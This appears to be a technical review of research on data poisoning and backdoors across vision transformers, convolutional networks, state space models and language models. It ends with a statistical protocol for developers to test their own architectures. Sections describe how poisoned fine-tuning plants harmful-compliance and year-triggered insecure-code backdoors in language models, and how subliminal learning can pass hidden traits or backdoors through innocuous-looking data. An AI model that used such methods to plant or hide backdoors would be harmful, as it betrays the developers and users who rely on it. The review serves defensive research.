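This is better evidence than the comparison of seven finished networks because the researchers changed only one component. It suggests that attention contributes to the vulnerability but doesn't account for all of it. The average fell by 13.5 points, less than half the 31.6-point gap between ViT-Base and ResMLP, though the comparison is rough because the test network was smaller.

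The loss of accuracy could explain part of the difference between the two versions of ViT-Small, since a network that recognises images less well might also respond less to triggers. But accuracy alone doesn't predict vulnerability across the seven networks. ResNet-18 is the least accurate but not the most resistant, and CaiT and PatchConv have almost the same accuracy but very different attack success rates.

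Subramanya and colleagues propose that attention lets a few patches dominate the result. In an attention layer, the new representation of patch *i* is a weighted sum over all patches,

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> *v*<sub>*j*</sub>, with *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>*ik*</sub></sup>.

Here *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the information that patch *j* supplies, and the score *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> depends on the content of both patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If all scores are equal, each patch has a weight of about 0.5%. If one patch's score is 8 higher than the rest, its weight is e<sup>8</sup>/(e<sup>8</sup> + 195), or about 94%. A patch containing a trigger could thus receive almost all the weight.

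ResMLP replaces *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> with numbers that are fixed after training, so a trigger gets the same weight as the background it replaces. This limits the trigger's influence somewhat, but it can still dominate if the values in its *v*<sub>*j*</sub> are much larger than those of other patches.

If this explanation is right, removing attention should help mainly against patch triggers. Yet the relative reduction was larger for WaNet, which uses no patch, than for BadNets. PatchConv doesn't fit well either, because it has an attention layer but about the same average success rate as ResNet-50. The explanation could still hold if attention has to act in many layers to have this effect.

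Heatmaps seem to offer more support. In the 2022 version of their paper, Subramanya and colleagues computed which region of a triggered image mattered most to each network. They then measured that region's overlap with the trigger, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The overlap was 0.66 for CaiT and 0.47 for ViT-Base, compared with 0.27 for PatchConv, 0.19 for VGG16, 0.07 for ResNet-18 and 0.04 for ResNet-50. CaiT and ViT-Base were also the networks most vulnerable to the hidden trigger.

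However, the researchers used different heatmap methods for transformers and convolutional networks. They tried three methods on ResNet-18, and none located the trigger. Yet the pasted patch was the only change to the image in successful attacks on ResNet-18, so it must have caused the error. Because heatmaps can miss the patch that controls a decision, they are poor evidence that triggers dominate only in transformers.

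### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network on the poisoned data and froze the others. The last layer computes a score *w*<sub>*c*</sub> · φ(*x*) for each class *c*, where φ(*x*) are the features from the frozen layers. Let Δ be the change in those features when the trigger is added. For the target class to beat the source class,

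(*w*<sub>target</sub> − *w*<sub>source</sub>) · (φ(*x*) + Δ) must be greater than 0.

Poisoned data can change the weights *w*, but Δ depends entirely on the earlier training. If a slight warp barely changes the frozen layers' output, the attack will usually fail, even if the same architecture could easily learn to detect the warp if all its layers were trained. The experiment therefore measures how much a trigger changes particular pretrained features, which may depend as much on pretraining as on architecture.

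The researchers acknowledge that the networks' pretraining may have used different methods and image augmentations. They consider comparisons among the transformer-type networks more informative because those networks shared a training framework. The ViT-Small test avoids differences in pretraining, but it covers only one small network.

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) took networks pretrained on the large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on three smaller datasets with up to 10% of the images poisoned. The networks included DeiT, a vision transformer with a training method that needs less data, and BiT, a convolutional network built for large-scale pretraining. The table gives the success rate (%) of the BadNets attack.

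| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.47 | 96.46 | 98.02 |
| DeiT | 97.82 | 95.62 | 95.77 |
| BiT | 97.09 | 94.77 | 96.94 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.17 | 94.33 | 96.16 |
| VGG11 | 96.95 | 91.21 | 88.57 |

ViT is again the most vulnerable network, but never by more than about one percentage point. WaNet's success rate was above 98% for every network and dataset, and at least 99.2% for VGG11. In Subramanya and colleagues' study, it was only 12.8% for the closely related VGG16. The two studies used different datasets, shares of poisoned images and training methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the frozen layers. The VGG11 result does show that a VGG network can learn a warping trigger very well.

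Architectures differ most when the attack is limited, and the differences nearly disappear when it is strong enough for success rates to approach 100%. Choosing a network without attention is therefore unlikely to keep the success rate near ResMLP's 26.0% if the whole network is fine-tuned on heavily poisoned data.

Doan and colleagues also tested whether backdoors depend on small regions by dividing test images into a grid and randomly removing or shuffling the squares. Removing even a few squares greatly reduced the success of a patch trigger on ViT. ViT's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and traffic sign images fell only slightly with almost half of each image removed. The convolutional networks lost much more accuracy on clean images, but their backdoors remained more effective.

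Doan and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may rely on smaller regions than ViT does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few patches dominate specifically in transformers. Another possible reason backdoors survived in convolutional networks is that the blank squares left in the image might resemble the square trigger. This could explain why removing more squares made the attack more successful in several experiments.

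By contrast, when Doan and colleagues blended a faint reflection into the whole image as the trigger, shuffling the squares greatly reduced ViT's accuracy on clean images but only slightly reduced the attack's success. Shuffling breaks up the object, but each square still contains part of the reflection. A vision transformer can thus learn a trigger that doesn't depend on any single patch.

### A white square that marks the class

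Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found that convolutional networks resisted a planted shortcut best and vision transformers worst, with MLPs in between. They trained all three on four sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, after adding a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, in a different place for each class. They judged resistance by how little accuracy differed between test images with the square and without it.

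This order disagrees with both earlier comparisons. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the compact transformers kept slightly more accuracy than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. In Subramanya and colleagues' experiment, ResMLP was more resistant on average than any convolutional network. The second disagreement may arise partly because "MLP" refers to two different designs. Suhail and Sethi's MLP connects all the pixel values directly, while ResMLP works on patches.

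The measure may also overstate reliance on the square in networks that recognise objects less well. If LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 both used the square whenever it was present, and without it were as accurate as if they had trained on clean data, the difference would be about 30 points for LeNet-5 and 6 points for ResNet-18, based on the clean CIFAR-10 accuracies in Wu and colleagues' study. The compact transformers in that study were also 5 to 7 points less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean data. Some of the gap that Suhail and Sethi found could therefore reflect weaker recognition of the content rather than greater reliance on the square.

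This shortcut is also harder for convolutional networks to use, because the square looks the same in every class and only its position reveals the label. A convolutional network often averages its filters' responses at the end, which removes much of the information about position. A vision transformer usually adds a position code to each patch, which makes the shortcut easy to use.

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a follow-up study, included transformers without these position codes. According to the results section, their performance was much closer to that of the convolutional networks. This suggests that position codes, rather than attention itself, cause much of the difference. But according to the paper's summary, transformers without the codes are especially likely to ignore the image content. The summary may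 refer to another shortcut in the study, a change in brightness, which a network can detect without knowing its position. For the white square, the results section fits better with how transformers work.

Both papers also found that networks relied more on the shortcut at higher learning rates and after longer training. This is a problem for any comparison that uses only one training recipe per architecture. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained their convolutional networks with the optimiser SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and their transformers with AdamW at 0.0005. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The results also don't show how either type of network would have done with the other's recipe.

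### Targeted poisoning of a small transformer

Training methods also make it hard to interpret the work of Peery (2023), in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, an undergraduate thesis on targeted misclassification. The attack, called Witches' Brew, starts with a test image and a wrong label for it. It then slightly alters training images that belong to the wrong class so as to minimise

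1 − cos(*g*<sub>target</sub>, *g*<sub>poison</sub>).

Here *g*<sub>target</sub> is the gradient for the test image with its wrong label, and *g*<sub>poison</sub> is the gradient for the altered images with their correct labels. The gradient determines how training changes the weights, so if the two point in the same direction, training on the altered images has a similar effect to training on the mislabelled test image.

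Peery first attacked DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, while fine-tuning it with its usual recipe, which blends pairs of training images. The attack altered 50 CIFAR-100 images (0.1%) by up to 32/255 per pixel value and failed in its only trial. Peery took this as a sign that vision transformers are unusually resistant to poisoning, because earlier work had reported high success rates against ResNet-18 models. But when Peery used a simpler recipe that only flipped and cropped images, altering 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) made all eight trained networks classify a particular dog as a frog.

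The two experiments differed in dataset, number of altered images, image size and augmentation, so neither result shows how resistant the architecture is. The eight successes are also weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be, because all eight networks trained on the same poisoned images with the same target dog.

Peery then tested whether an attacker could save effort by altering only some of the patches in each poisoned image. With four patches per image, altering one or two failed in all seven runs, while altering three succeeded in all five. With larger images of 16 patches, altering eight failed in all three runs and altering twelve succeeded in all three. Eight were enough when Peery also chose more carefully which images and patches to alter. Success seemed to depend on the share of the image altered. This attack puts no trigger in the test image, so the result doesn't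 contradict the claim that a trigger patch can dominate a transformer's decision. But it suggests that this weakness, if it exists, doesn't make every kind of poisoning easier.

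## Language models, state space models and model size

In sequence models, the evidence that size and starting weights affect sensitivity to poisoned data is clearer than the evidence that architecture does. Larger language models usually learn more of an unwanted behaviour from the same poisoned fine-tuning data, and hidden traits pass most strongly between copies of the same model. Researchers have proved that one correctly labelled example can mislead a state space model, but they have not proved that a transformer would be less vulnerable.

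### A correct example that misleads a state space model

Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, study an attack that plants no pattern and changes no label. At each step *k*, their model reads a number *x*<sub>*k*</sub>, updates its state *s*<sub>*k*</sub> and produces an output *y*<sub>*k*</sub>:

*s*<sub>*k*</sub> = *A* *s*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *B* *x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *y*<sub>*k*</sub> = *C* *s*<sub>*k*</sub>.

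The state has *d* components, and the numbers *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*d*</sub> on the diagonal of *A* determine how fast each one fades. A component with a value of 0 forgets its input after one step, and one with a value of 1 never forgets. If all entries of *B* and *C* are 1, the output multiplies an input from *m* steps earlier by

*a*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*d*</sub><sup>*m*</sup>.

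A smaller model, the teacher, supplies the labels. Its state has two components, one that never fades and one that vanishes after one step, so it gives every earlier input a weight of 1. The model being trained, the student, has at least eight components and can fit short sequences in many ways. To match the teacher on sequences of every length, the student needs one component with *a* close to 1 and the rest with *a* close to 0.

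Suppose the only training example is a 1 followed by six 0s, with the correct label 1. The 1 comes six steps before the end, so the sixth powers of the student's *a* values must add up to 1. If those values start near zero, gradient descent increases each one at a rate proportional to its fifth power. A value that starts twice as large as the others therefore grows 32 times as fast and reaches 1 before they have moved far, and the student generalises.

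If the training data also includes a second example, five 0s followed by a 1 and a 0, again with the correct label of 1, the student has to make the *a* values themselves add up to 1 to fit it. This pushes all of them up at the same rate, whatever their size, so the largest loses its advantage. The student can then settle on a solution that fits both examples but doesn't match the teacher. With eight components, for instance, two values of about 0.89 and six of about −0.13 fit both examples almost exactly, but they give an input from 20 steps earlier a weight of about 0.2 instead of 1.

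Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding this one example can stop a student from generalising when it otherwise would have. The theorem does not show that the failure is large or common. For eight components and sequences of seven numbers, it guarantees an error of only about 0.001, and it holds only for some starting values.

The result also limits how far simplicity bias can explain shortcuts. If training always found the simplest solution that fits the data, the second example would change nothing, because that solution fits it too. Here the preference for simplicity depends on the path training takes, and an attacker can change that path with correct data.

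The researchers added sequences whose last elements are relatively large. The errors in the table are scaled so that a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

| Setting | Without the added sequences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem's setting | 0.00127 | 0.0501 |
| More training sequences, *B* and *C* also learned | 0.194 | 16.62 |
| State space model inside a nonlinear network | 0.00164 | 0.0545 |

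The paper's claim that a few sequences can completely ruin generalisation holds only in the second setting. In the other two, the error grew more than thirtyfold but reached only about 5% of the error of a model that always outputs 0.

Slutzky and colleagues also attacked S4, a network built from state space models, which they trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. To make the network misclassify 10 or 20 chosen test images, they added between 500 and 5,000 correctly labelled images with faint noise, almost all of it in the last 3% of the sequence. In five of six experiments, accuracy on the chosen images fell from 70–90% to 0–10%. In the sixth, it fell from 25% to 10%.

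This experiment is weak evidence of a vulnerability specific to state space models. The researchers computed the noise by gradient matching, which is also the method behind Witches' Brew, an attack that Peery used successfully on a small vision transformer. They did not attack a transformer or convolutional network for comparison, and they say that noise with a different pattern could also work.

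It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to models used in practice. It assumes starting values near zero, but developers of modern state space models often choose starting values that help the model remember early inputs. The experiments that follow the theory closely are small, and the larger experiment uses S4 rather than Mamba, a newer design in which the input changes how the state updates.

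### No matched comparison of sequence architectures

A brief search found no study that trains a transformer and a Mamba-type or mixture-of-experts model of similar size on the same poisoned data. Such a study would also need to match the models' pretraining and tune each model's training recipe separately.

The closest comparison is *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026). It reports that a short text can make Mamba lose earlier information, while transformers don't degrade in the same way. The attacker changes the text that a trained model reads, not its training data, so despite the title this is not data poisoning as defined here.

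For images, *BadVim* (2024) concludes that state space mechanisms pose significant risks to backdoor robustness. *BadViM* (Wu, 2025), a separate paper with almost the same name, still calls the vulnerability of state space models to backdoors "critically underexplored".

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. *BadMoE* (2025) and *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) study backdoors in mixture-of-experts language models. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model, but that doesn't show whether doing so is easier than in an ordinary transformer.

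### Larger models and poisoned fine-tuning

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 openly available language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The models came from eight families: Yi 1.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Qwen 1.5 and 2, and Llama 2, 3 and 3.1. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (100 examples) were poisoned. The models trained on each set five times.

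The researchers used three kinds of poison and scored how much more strongly each model showed the unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning than before. They estimated the effect of size within model families, controlling for the poison rate. The table converts their estimates to the effect of a tenfold increase in size, assuming they used natural logarithms. The *p*-value is the probability of an effect at least this strong if size made no difference.

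| Poisoned examples | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.055 | 0.129 |

For the harmful requests, going from the smallest to the largest model would raise the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.24. The evidence for a size effect is weakest for the code poison, which is the only backdoor of the three.

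Gemma 2 was an exception to this trend. Bowen and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that larger Gemma 2 models learned less from the harmful answers than smaller ones did. The probability was above 99.9% for the political bias but only 64% for the code. The smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust. The size effect was significant in nearly every test when Gemma 2 was excluded, but excluding a family because it contradicts the trend is not evidence that the trend is more general.

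The researchers' scoring and training methods may explain part of the effect. Their score for harmful requests rewards specific and convincing answers, so a larger model can score higher just because it writes better answers. They also used one learning rate for all models, although Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples it takes to create a backdoor.

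An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), had mixed results on the effect of model size. It used 100 poisoned examples to make models misread negative texts as positive. According to Bowen and colleagues, the error rate was 40% for a model with 770 million weights and nearly 100% for models with 3 and 11 billion. But in a second attack, meant to make models perform badly on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

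Bowen and colleagues' result is compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found in pretraining, because the two studies measured different things. Souly and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor as the model and its dataset grow. Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset the same size and measured how strongly a given number of examples changes models of different sizes. They also started from models that were already trained, and even their lowest poison rate was about 3,000 times the share of Souly and colleagues' largest corpus that 250 documents made up.

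Hu and colleagues found in their pretraining experiments that their backdoor worked much better in larger models, which agrees with Bowen and colleagues' main result. In image classifiers, however, making a network wider had no consistent effect on how much it relied on a planted pixel. The evidence that larger models learn more from poison is therefore good for language models, but there are exceptions, and the pattern may not hold for other kinds of model.

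### Traits that pass between copies of a model

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. They called this *subliminal learning*. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction, but after fine-tuning it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

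Their theorem explains why a shared start can have this effect. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the weights from which both models start and θ<sub>T</sub> the teacher's weights after a small change. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If *J* describes how much each of these outputs changes with each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*(θ<sub>T</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>). With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, the student's first step is approximately

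η *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J* (θ<sub>T</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>).

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is η‖*J*(θ<sub>T</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>)‖², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change was a training step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step also increases that preference, or at least doesn't reduce it.

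The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be close to zero. It also treats the teacher's training as one small step, a simplification that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons and the guarantee no longer holds, although transfer may still occur.

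An experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect without language. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that training ignores. A teacher network learns to classify digits, which also changes its extra outputs because all outputs share earlier layers. A student network with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognises digits far better than chance, although it never trained on a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues predict from their analysis that fewer extra outputs will transfer less, because they constrain the shared layers in fewer directions.

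In subliminal learning, the student acquires its preference for owls because the weight changes that help it imitate the numbers also change its answers to other questions. This is not a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because the input has no feature that could serve as one. A question about favourite animals contains no number list, and the training data never link a number to an owl.

### How robust the transfer is

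Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, whose *rank* limits how many independent directions the change can have. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it. Before this training, the model's rate was 8.9%. The training prompt acted somewhat like a trigger, though nobody had intended it to.

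*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that LoRA is responsible. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks produced the most transfer. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer.

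For each rank, Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can become, not what a typical developer should expect. The results do show that full fine-tuning doesn't prevent transfer when there is enough data. Keeping a model close to its starting weights doesn't necessarily help either, since penalties on large weight changes increased the transfer.

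Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student models must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because otherwise the same number patterns would not correspond to the same traits in both networks. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained students on numbers from teachers biased towards an animal, and control students on numbers from the same models without the bias. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and by how much those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

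| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
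| OLMo, different start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every row, so it doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights. But it was much stronger between copies of the same finished model. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped in Pythia and made little difference in OLMo. This fits the theorem, in which the starting weights that matter are those the student has when it begins to imitate the teacher. For a language model, these are normally the weights of the pretrained base model.

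The medians also overstate the typical gain for different models, because they leave out every student that failed to beat all the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that had also made the students worse at modelling language.

Tang and colleagues found that being a copy of the teacher helped a student less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished number lists. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the probabilities can reveal the preference directly, even if the text never mentions an animal. In a related test that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one,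 but some remained between copies of the same model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts mostly through a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Nearly all the transfer disappeared when they removed that direction while the teacher generated numbers, and adding it to a model without the instruction made that model's numbers pass on the preference.

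Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have since transferred learned capabilities and backdoors in the same way. An attacker could therefore hide a backdoor in data that look unrelated to it. The attack would be most likely to work if the victim fine-tunes the same base model that generated the data.

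## Testing the architectures you are choosing between

Published comparisons disagree about which architectures resist poisoning, partly because they use different data, training recipes and attacks. A developer choosing between two or three networks can remove these differences by poisoning a copy of their own training set and training every candidate on it. This takes many training runs, because attack success often varies more between classes than between architectures.

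### What the benchmarks standardise

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt several attacks as originally published, then changed one detail at a time. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 69% of trials, but only 11% when the network's pretraining included random cropping and flipping. The success rate of a clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 10% when they halved the perturbation budget to 8/255. Both effects are larger than most published gaps between architectures, even though neither change involves the architecture.

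Their benchmark holds these details constant. Every attack gets the same randomly drawn images and classes and the same perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, an attack may alter 25 of the 2,500 images used for fine-tuning or 500 of the 50,000 used for training from scratch, and each result averages 100 trials. But the benchmark compares attacks rather than networks, and all its networks are convolutional.

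*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences on four datasets, with poison fractions from 0.1% to 10%. One of its four networks is a vision transformer. This is a different team from the one behind the one-pixel shortcut. You can download the poisoned data and trained networks from their website.

Researchers still use these networks, but not all contain a working backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that some transformers trained with 1% poisoned data reached attack success rates of only about 40–70%. One attack stayed below 5% on every available transformer. Transformers may resist that attack, or it may have needed different settings.

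Neither benchmark covers availability poisoning. The one-pixel shortcut and the synthetic noise from Yu and colleagues are suitable for testing that threat because they don't need a surrogate model.

### A controlled comparison

1. Decide what an attacker would want the model to do and how many examples one outsider could place in the data.
2. Choose a published benchmark perturbation that nobody computed with any of the candidates, such as a fixed patch.
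3. Copy the training data to an isolated system and set aside clean test images.
4. Train every candidate on the clean copy with the same augmentation. Adjust the recipes or model sizes until the candidates' accuracies are as close as possible.
5. Poison the copy and train each candidate end to end, exactly as for production.
6. Repeat this with several poison counts, random seeds and pairs of source and target classes. Use the same pairs and the same poisoned images for every candidate.
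7. Delete the poisoned data and all networks trained on it, and keep only the measurements.

The isolation and deletion matter because nobody could recognise a leftover backdoored network by its accuracy on ordinary images.

To find a realistic poison count, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names. The most common source website supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. Developers can make the same count for their own sources.

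The surrogate shouldn't be one of the candidates. In the same study, Witches' Brew images computed with a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against a ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Some or all of ResNet-18's apparent weakness may come from the match with the surrogate.

Accuracy is easier to match on some datasets than others. In BackdoorBench, the four networks' clean accuracies ranged from 92.09% to 96.56% on CIFAR-10, but from 44.94% to 76.98% on Tiny ImageNet. If the candidates' accuracies can't be matched, the developer should report the gap and treat small differences in attack success with caution.

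The number of layers you retrain can change the result. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested their attack on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The network classified 50.4% of triggered images correctly when they retrained only its last layer and 64.6% when they retrained its last three, so the attack was weaker when more layers could change.

For each candidate architecture, the developer should report clean accuracy, the attack success rate at every poison count including zero, and the poison count at which the effect reaches half its maximum. For availability poisoning, accuracy on clean test images replaces the attack success rate.

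### Why a curve says more than one point

A dose-response curve shows how an effect grows with the dose, which here is the number of poisoned examples. In one example, Saha and colleagues used an AlexNet that distinguishes two ImageNet classes and added between 50 and 400 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The table converts their accuracies into error rates.

| Poisoned images | Triggered images misclassified | Increase over the clean network (percentage points) |
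|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | – |
| 50 | 39.5% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 56.3% | 55.0 |
| 200 | 70.0% | 68.7 |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.3 |

Half the largest measured increase in error rate is about 38.7 points, which the attack reaches at roughly 51 images. The first 50 poisoned images therefore raise the error rate about as much as the next 350. But the error rate was still rising at 400 images, so the true maximum may be higher, and reaching half of it would then take more images. A good test starts with counts too small to have an effect and keeps doubling them until the error rate levels off.

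A report of the half-maximum count should also give the maximum, because two networks could both reach half their maximum at 50 images even if the attack's success rate levels off at 30% in one and 95% in the other.

Testing at a single poison count may miss a difference between architectures, because the attack fails on every network if the count is too low and succeeds on every network if it is too high. The ranking can also reverse at a different count. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw such a reversal between two attacks when they enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images and kept the poison fraction at 1%. The success rate of the convex polytope attack, a targeted attack, fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from about 6% to 92%. Curves for two architectures could cross in the same way. This result is also a reason to test on the full dataset, since poisoning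 the same fraction of a small sample can give a very different success rate.

A defence can work better against a backdoor when more of the training data is poisoned. In BackdoorBench, further training on clean images weakened one backdoor much more when 10% of the training data was poisoned than when 5% was. A developer who plans to use such a defence should include it in the test and not assume that the largest number of poisoned examples will do the most harm.

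### Sampling error

Suppose a developer tests each network on ten class pairs with 50 test images per pair, as in Subramanya and colleagues' comparison. Images from the same pair share a source class, a target class and a poisoned training run, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on them together. The independent units are therefore the ten pairs. If the developer treated all 500 images as independent, they would calculate a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for a success rate near 60%, which would understate the uncertainty.

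Assume that success rates vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each network's mean then has a standard error of

20 / √10 ≈ 6.3 points,

and the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of pairs has one of

√(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 8.9 points.

The table applies this to the BadNets results. The intervals use the *t*-distribution, which allows for the small number of pairs.

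| Comparison | Success rates | Gap (percentage points) | Gap ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base and ResNet-18 | 69.6% and 56.2% | 13.4 | 1.5 | −5 to 32 |
| ViT-Base and ResMLP | 69.6% and 27.0% | 42.6 | 4.8 | 24 to 61 |

The gap between ViT-Base and ResNet-18 could easily arise by chance, so it is only weak evidence that the two networks differ. There is strong evidence that ViT-Base and ResMLP differ in this set-up, but the gap between them can't show that the architecture is the reason.

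The assumed spread of 20 points is somewhat cautious, since Saha and colleagues reported 14.8 points for the hidden trigger on the same ten pairs. With their value, the smaller gap would be about twice its standard error, which is borderline.

Using more test images per pair would barely help. With 50 images, chance differences between images add about 7 points to the spread within each pair. Removing this variation would lower the standard error of a mean from 6.3 to about 5.9 points, whereas testing 40 pairs instead of 10 would halve it.

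### Using the same pairs for every network

Some pairs are easy to attack whatever the network. If every candidate faces the same pairs, the developer can subtract one network's success rate from the other's within each pair, which cancels much of this shared difficulty. With *n* pairs, a spread of *s* and a correlation of ρ between the two networks' results, the standard error of the average difference is

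*s* √(2(1 − ρ)/*n*).

With ten pairs, a spread of 20 points and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points instead of 8.9. The 13.4-point gap would then have a 95% interval of about 2 to 24 points, which excludes zero. The correlation of 0.7 is illustrative, and a developer should calculate the actual value from the results for each pair.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for comparing language models and calls the gain in precision "free". Under the same assumptions as before, pairing also reduces the number of class pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference from about 63 per network to about 19.

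A simpler calculation requires no assumption about the spread. In Subramanya and colleagues' hidden-trigger results, ViT-Base was more vulnerable than ResNet-50 in all nine untied pairs. If the two networks were equally likely to do worse in each pair, the same network would do worse in all nine only 1 time in 256.

Repeated seeds reduce the noise from training, but ten pairs with three seeds each are still ten independent units, so the developer should first average the results across seeds within each pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where pairing lowers the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

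Comparing many networks also makes false positives more likely. Seven networks allow 21 pairwise comparisons, so about one would look significant at the 5% level even if none of the networks differed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those the developer doesn't intend to report.

### Ways the test can mislead

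A low success rate can mean that the attack failed for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned two further transformers for 5 epochs with BadNets but 20 with WaNet to get high enough success rates. If they had stopped at 5 with WaNet, the networks might have appeared to resist it. It helps to include a network on which the chosen attack is known to work. If the attack fails there too, the test provides no evidence about whether the candidates resist it.

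The ranking can also depend on the trigger. In BackdoorBench, BadNets worked especially well on VGG19, but triggers that vary from image to image generally worked less well on it than on the other two convolutional networks. A developer should therefore test at least one patch trigger and one that covers the whole image. Still, an attacker who knows the chosen architecture might design a stronger attack for it, so a good result doesn't set an upper limit on the risk.

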